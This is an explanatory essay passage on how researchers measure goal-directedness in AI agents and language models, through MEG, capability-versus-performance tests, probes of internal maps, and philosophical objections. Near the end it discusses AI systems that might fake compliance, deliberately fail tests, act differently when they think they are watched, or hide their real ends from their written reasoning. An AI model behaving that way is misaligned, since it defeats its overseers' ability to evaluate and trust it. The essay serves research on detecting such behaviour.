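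The method can at least tell an agent with the wrong aim from an incompetent one. Langosco and colleagues applied it in a small grid where any open square might be the goal. By this test, a system that reliably went to where its target used to be was almost certainly an agent, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere had only a 7 per cent chance of being one. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

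Something can be an agent in this sense without representing its goal. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can choose strong moves just by responding to the position on the board. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing this network as a device would mean listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, so it is much shorter to say that it wants to win.

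### How well does an end predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett's idea that we may attribute an end when doing so helps us predict behaviour. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), quantifies how much the attribution helps.

Imagine a mouse in the middle of a corridor. There is cheese at one end, equally often the left and the right, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. How well does the hypothesis that it is after the cheese predict this? A perfect cheese-seeker would never go the wrong way, but a less competent one sometimes would. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible level of success. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, so that they assume nothing else about the mouse. MEG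 is the score of whichever of these policies predicts the mouse best:

MEG(π) = max over *p* of E_π [ Σ ( log *p*(*d* | *o*) − log 1/*k* ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, *p* ranges over the policies just described, and the sum runs over the mouse's decisions. For each decision, *d* is the option the mouse takes, *o* is what it observes, and *k* is the number of options. The second term subtracts the score of a pure guess.

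Suppose the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1. The candidate policies choose with probabilities proportional to exp(β × utility), the rule we used for Ana. When β is ln 2, the predicted probability of going to the cheese is 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the mouse exactly. The score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0. Multiplying the utilities by a constant does not change the score, because a different β then gives the same prediction.

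A mouse that went *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give such a mouse a negative score. But that would assume that the mouse is not trying and failing to reach the cheese, and we cannot learn this from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued.

MEG would not have revealed the CoinRun agent's true aim during training either. The coin was at the end of the level, so the aim of getting the coin and the aim of reaching the end predicted the agent's moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends on the situations an agent meets, and suggest that changing those situations might help to separate its true aims from spurious ones.

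### Ends and the steps towards them

MEG measures evidence, and an agent that achieves something easy gives little evidence that it was trying. MacDermott and colleagues showed this with an agent that had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff. As they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, the score of the best policy fell, because more policies would have done well. When they searched instead for whatever end gave the highest score, that score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area and so looked as though it wanted only the nearest squares. But they had chosen the policy because it was best for the whole area, so the end with the highest score was narrower than the one the policy was designed to serve.

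They also prove that if, once we know certain intermediate states, an agent's decisions give us no further information about the end, MEG is at least as high for those states as for the end. Suppose Ruth's extra accounts can get her to the seaside only by earning her money, and nothing else links the accounts to the seaside. An observer will then find at least as much evidence that she is after the money as that she is after the seaside. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the observer therefore need not look far into the future, since an agent with an aim for next week must already show one tomorrow. But he also cannot tell from the score whether the money or the seaside is Ruth's final end.

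The theorem does not apply when the best means depends on circumstances that also affect the end. For example, Janet goes to the fridge on some days and to the shop on others, depending on where she can find a mango. Neither place predicts her movements as well as the mango does. So variety in the means helps the observer here, because no single means can be mistaken for the end.

### Able but not trying

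An agent may do badly at a task because it is not pursuing the end we have in mind, or because it lacks the ability to achieve it. Tom Everitt and colleagues try to separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They first measure a model's relevant abilities in controlled tasks. They then work out how well it could do on a larger task if it used these abilities fully, and compare this with how well it actually does.

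Suppose two agents have to find the heavier of two parcels, and each may compare them three times. Separate tests show that the first agent gets a single comparison right 80 per cent of the time and the second 70 per cent. If their errors are independent and they go with the majority of three comparisons, the first should be right about 90 per cent of the time and the second 78 per cent. But the first is right only 80 per cent of the time, as if it had made only one comparison, while the second is right 78 per cent of the time. The second agent therefore makes fuller use of its abilities, even though the first performs slightly better.

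*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues found goal-directedness in language models to be measurably different from performance and to generalise across tasks. If an agent held back on one task but not on others, we would suspect that the tests had missed something about that task.

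They could still have missed a more general ability. The first agent may not have realised that further comparisons would help, and nobody measured whether it could. Arghal and colleagues describe a similar problem in partly hidden mazes. GPT-5.1-Thinking, an OpenAI model, kept retracing its steps and heading for dead ends it already knew about. Its written reasoning was mostly about where it was and hardly ever about where it had been. An observer who counted only its steps might have concluded that it did not much care about getting out.

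### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. Two of their objections concern ends that an agent cannot affect. If there is no cheese in the mouse's grid, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. If there is a black hole in place of the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes, every route is again equally good, and a mouse that wandered at random would appear to pursue the black hole perfectly.

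MEG gives a score of zero in the first case, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores zero for an end it cannot influence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. This reply seems weak, because a score of zero means only that the behaviour is no evidence of the end, not that the mouse has no such end. The mouse may be looking for something that is not there, like the cat at the empty mousehole.

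Rajcic and Søgaard think the answer about the black hole depends on how we model the situation, because the mouse's choices lead to different places on the way. But if we ask only whether the mouse is trying to end up in the hole, the definition gives a score of zero however we model the situation. Every policy does equally well, so the most random policy at that level of success picks actions purely at random. The model matters only if we also ask whether the mouse preferred one way of falling in.

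A measure could also decline to give a verdict. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare an agent's chance of bringing about an outcome, *P*, with the best and worst chances that any reasonable policy would have had:

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention-quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time has a quotient of 0.8, and the mouse that avoids it as often has a quotient of 0.2. If there is no cheese, or no escape from the black hole, the best and worst chances are equal and the scope of agency is zero. Cano Córdoba and colleagues would then call the evidence insufficient and look at similar situations in which the agent could have made a difference. In their main example, a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian, and an investigator might ask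 what the car would have done if it had been going more slowly or if the pedestrian had been visible sooner.

### Which end, exactly?

Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to describe an end is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat now or keep for later, or it may just want to stop being hungry. This is Scheffler's problem of multiple goals, which also came up for people in the example of Fiona's minnow.

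Experiments can answer some of these questions. We can replace the cheese with another piece, or feed the mouse beforehand. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so its target was closer to "something yellow" than to "a line". But each experiment compares only a few descriptions, and a measure can score only the descriptions we give it. The windy grid also suggests that we cannot simply choose the description with the highest score.

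In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice want the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may have expected it to wonder. The usual model leaves out this mutual reasoning because it treats everything except the agent as a fixed environment. Models that include it need much more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. In a laboratory, we could replace the second mouse with a decoy that follows a known rule, which would give the first mouse a fixed environment again. We cannot do this with a system that is already dealing with people and other machines, so the objection is a serious one for such systems.

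Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures capture only how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They are right that the score depends on the variables and ends we choose, and MacDermott and colleagues admit that the score is uninformative if we let an agent's end be to do exactly what it does. But once we have chosen which ends to compare, the result depends on the agent's behaviour. The CoinRun agent ran through the wall 114 times out of 114, regardless of how we model it.

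### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues studied how a language model behaved when they had told it its goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when they reflected or rotated the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. We would expect this if the model was responding to the task and not to the look of particular grids.

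They then added a key. When a locked door stood between the model and the goal, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Its wrong moves were towards the key 75 per cent of the time.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode its instructions. If so, the key attracted it as the extra keys attracted Langosco and colleagues' agent. But the instructions also said that keys open doors, and told the model to fetch the key before trying to open one. It may therefore have picked up the key because it expected to need it, much as Ana might go to the supermarket because she expects to find the baker there. Researchers could test this by telling the model plainly that there were no doors.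 If it still went for the key, a mistaken expectation would be a less likely explanation.

### The map inside

Behaviour alone cannot tell us whether a wrong move comes from a wrong end or from a wrong picture of the grid, so Arghal and colleagues looked for that picture inside the model. They recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and trained a second, smaller network, called a *probe*, to work out from them what was in each square. Their best probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It was imprecise about walls, but on average it placed the goal and the model's own position within two squares of their true locations.

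Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's moves made sense on this decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of the moves were the best possible ones on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

The figures support this less clearly than they seem to. About 87 per cent of the moves were right on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the map that supposedly guided it. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so even an inaccurate map would make some wrong moves look right by luck. Arghal and colleagues reply that the decoded map is too definite, because it shows one position for the goal when the model may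 be unsure between several. When they allowed for several possible positions, the decoded maps predicted the moves better than the real grid. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to fit one of them.

The probe may also be reading a map that the model does not use. To test this, Arghal and colleagues took activations from a run with a different goal position or starting square and copied them into the original run. If the copied activations guided the model, it should have moved as though it were on the other grid. Copying a single layer of the network did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts, but copying every layer at once always changed it. Information about the grid therefore seems to be spread over many layers, and nobody has yet shown that the part the probe reads determines the model's moves.

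If we could show that a decoded map guided the model's moves, we would have the kind of inner evidence about its beliefs that we lacked for Ana. The experiment does not yet help us discover an unknown end, because Arghal and colleagues gave the model its end in the instructions.

Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical that anyone could identify an end by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They argue that different networks can realise the same goal in such different ways that they share no common sign of it. But a network that sorts points into two groups has an end only in a very weak sense, and they allow that their probes may be at fault. Their other argument is more persuasive. A mouse may be searching for cheese although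 it is only aware of seeking something yellow. To identify its aim, we would also need to know that the yellow things in its world are cheese, and even a perfect reading of its inner states would not include that fact.

### What does a chatbot want?

Philosophers have also begun to ask what chatbots want. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman do so in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025), which they call an interpretationist guide. For an interpretationist, a chatbot wants to help people if wanting this is part of the best interpretation of what it does. It is hard to find behaviour that would count against that interpretation. MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little by measuring how well a model's text serves the end of producing that text. We would have to pick an effect outside the conversation, such as solving the person's problem, and see whether the chatbot changes its answer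 when the old one no longer has that effect.

Even then, a chatbot that wanted to help and one that wanted its makers' approval might say the same things. The CoinRun test separated the coin from the end of the level, but the agent was not aware of being tested. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with other ends could behave as its makers wish, or deliberately fail a test, to serve those ends. If it could recognise a test, the observer would learn only how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching. Likewise, the man who married for money could be found out once he had the money, but only if he did not suspect a trap.

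Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can also read what the models were apparently trying to do. Rajcic and Søgaard mention studies in which this reasoning revealed goals that departed from the model's instructions. They object that interpreting the reasoning takes much subjective judgement, and that the situations in these studies may be unlike real use. But the reasoning comes before the action, like Ana's answer when we ask her as she leaves the house. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, a probe could predict the model's next move 66 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, and only 42 per cent of the time before. This suggests that the model made some of its choice while reasoning, rather than just explaining a choice it had already made.

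But picking the next square involves much less than having an end, and a model could leave its real end out of what it writes. We could check by treating the written reasoning as a prediction about the model's behaviour. If a model writes that it is doing something to pass a test, we can arrange for it to pass no matter what it does, and see whether it stops.
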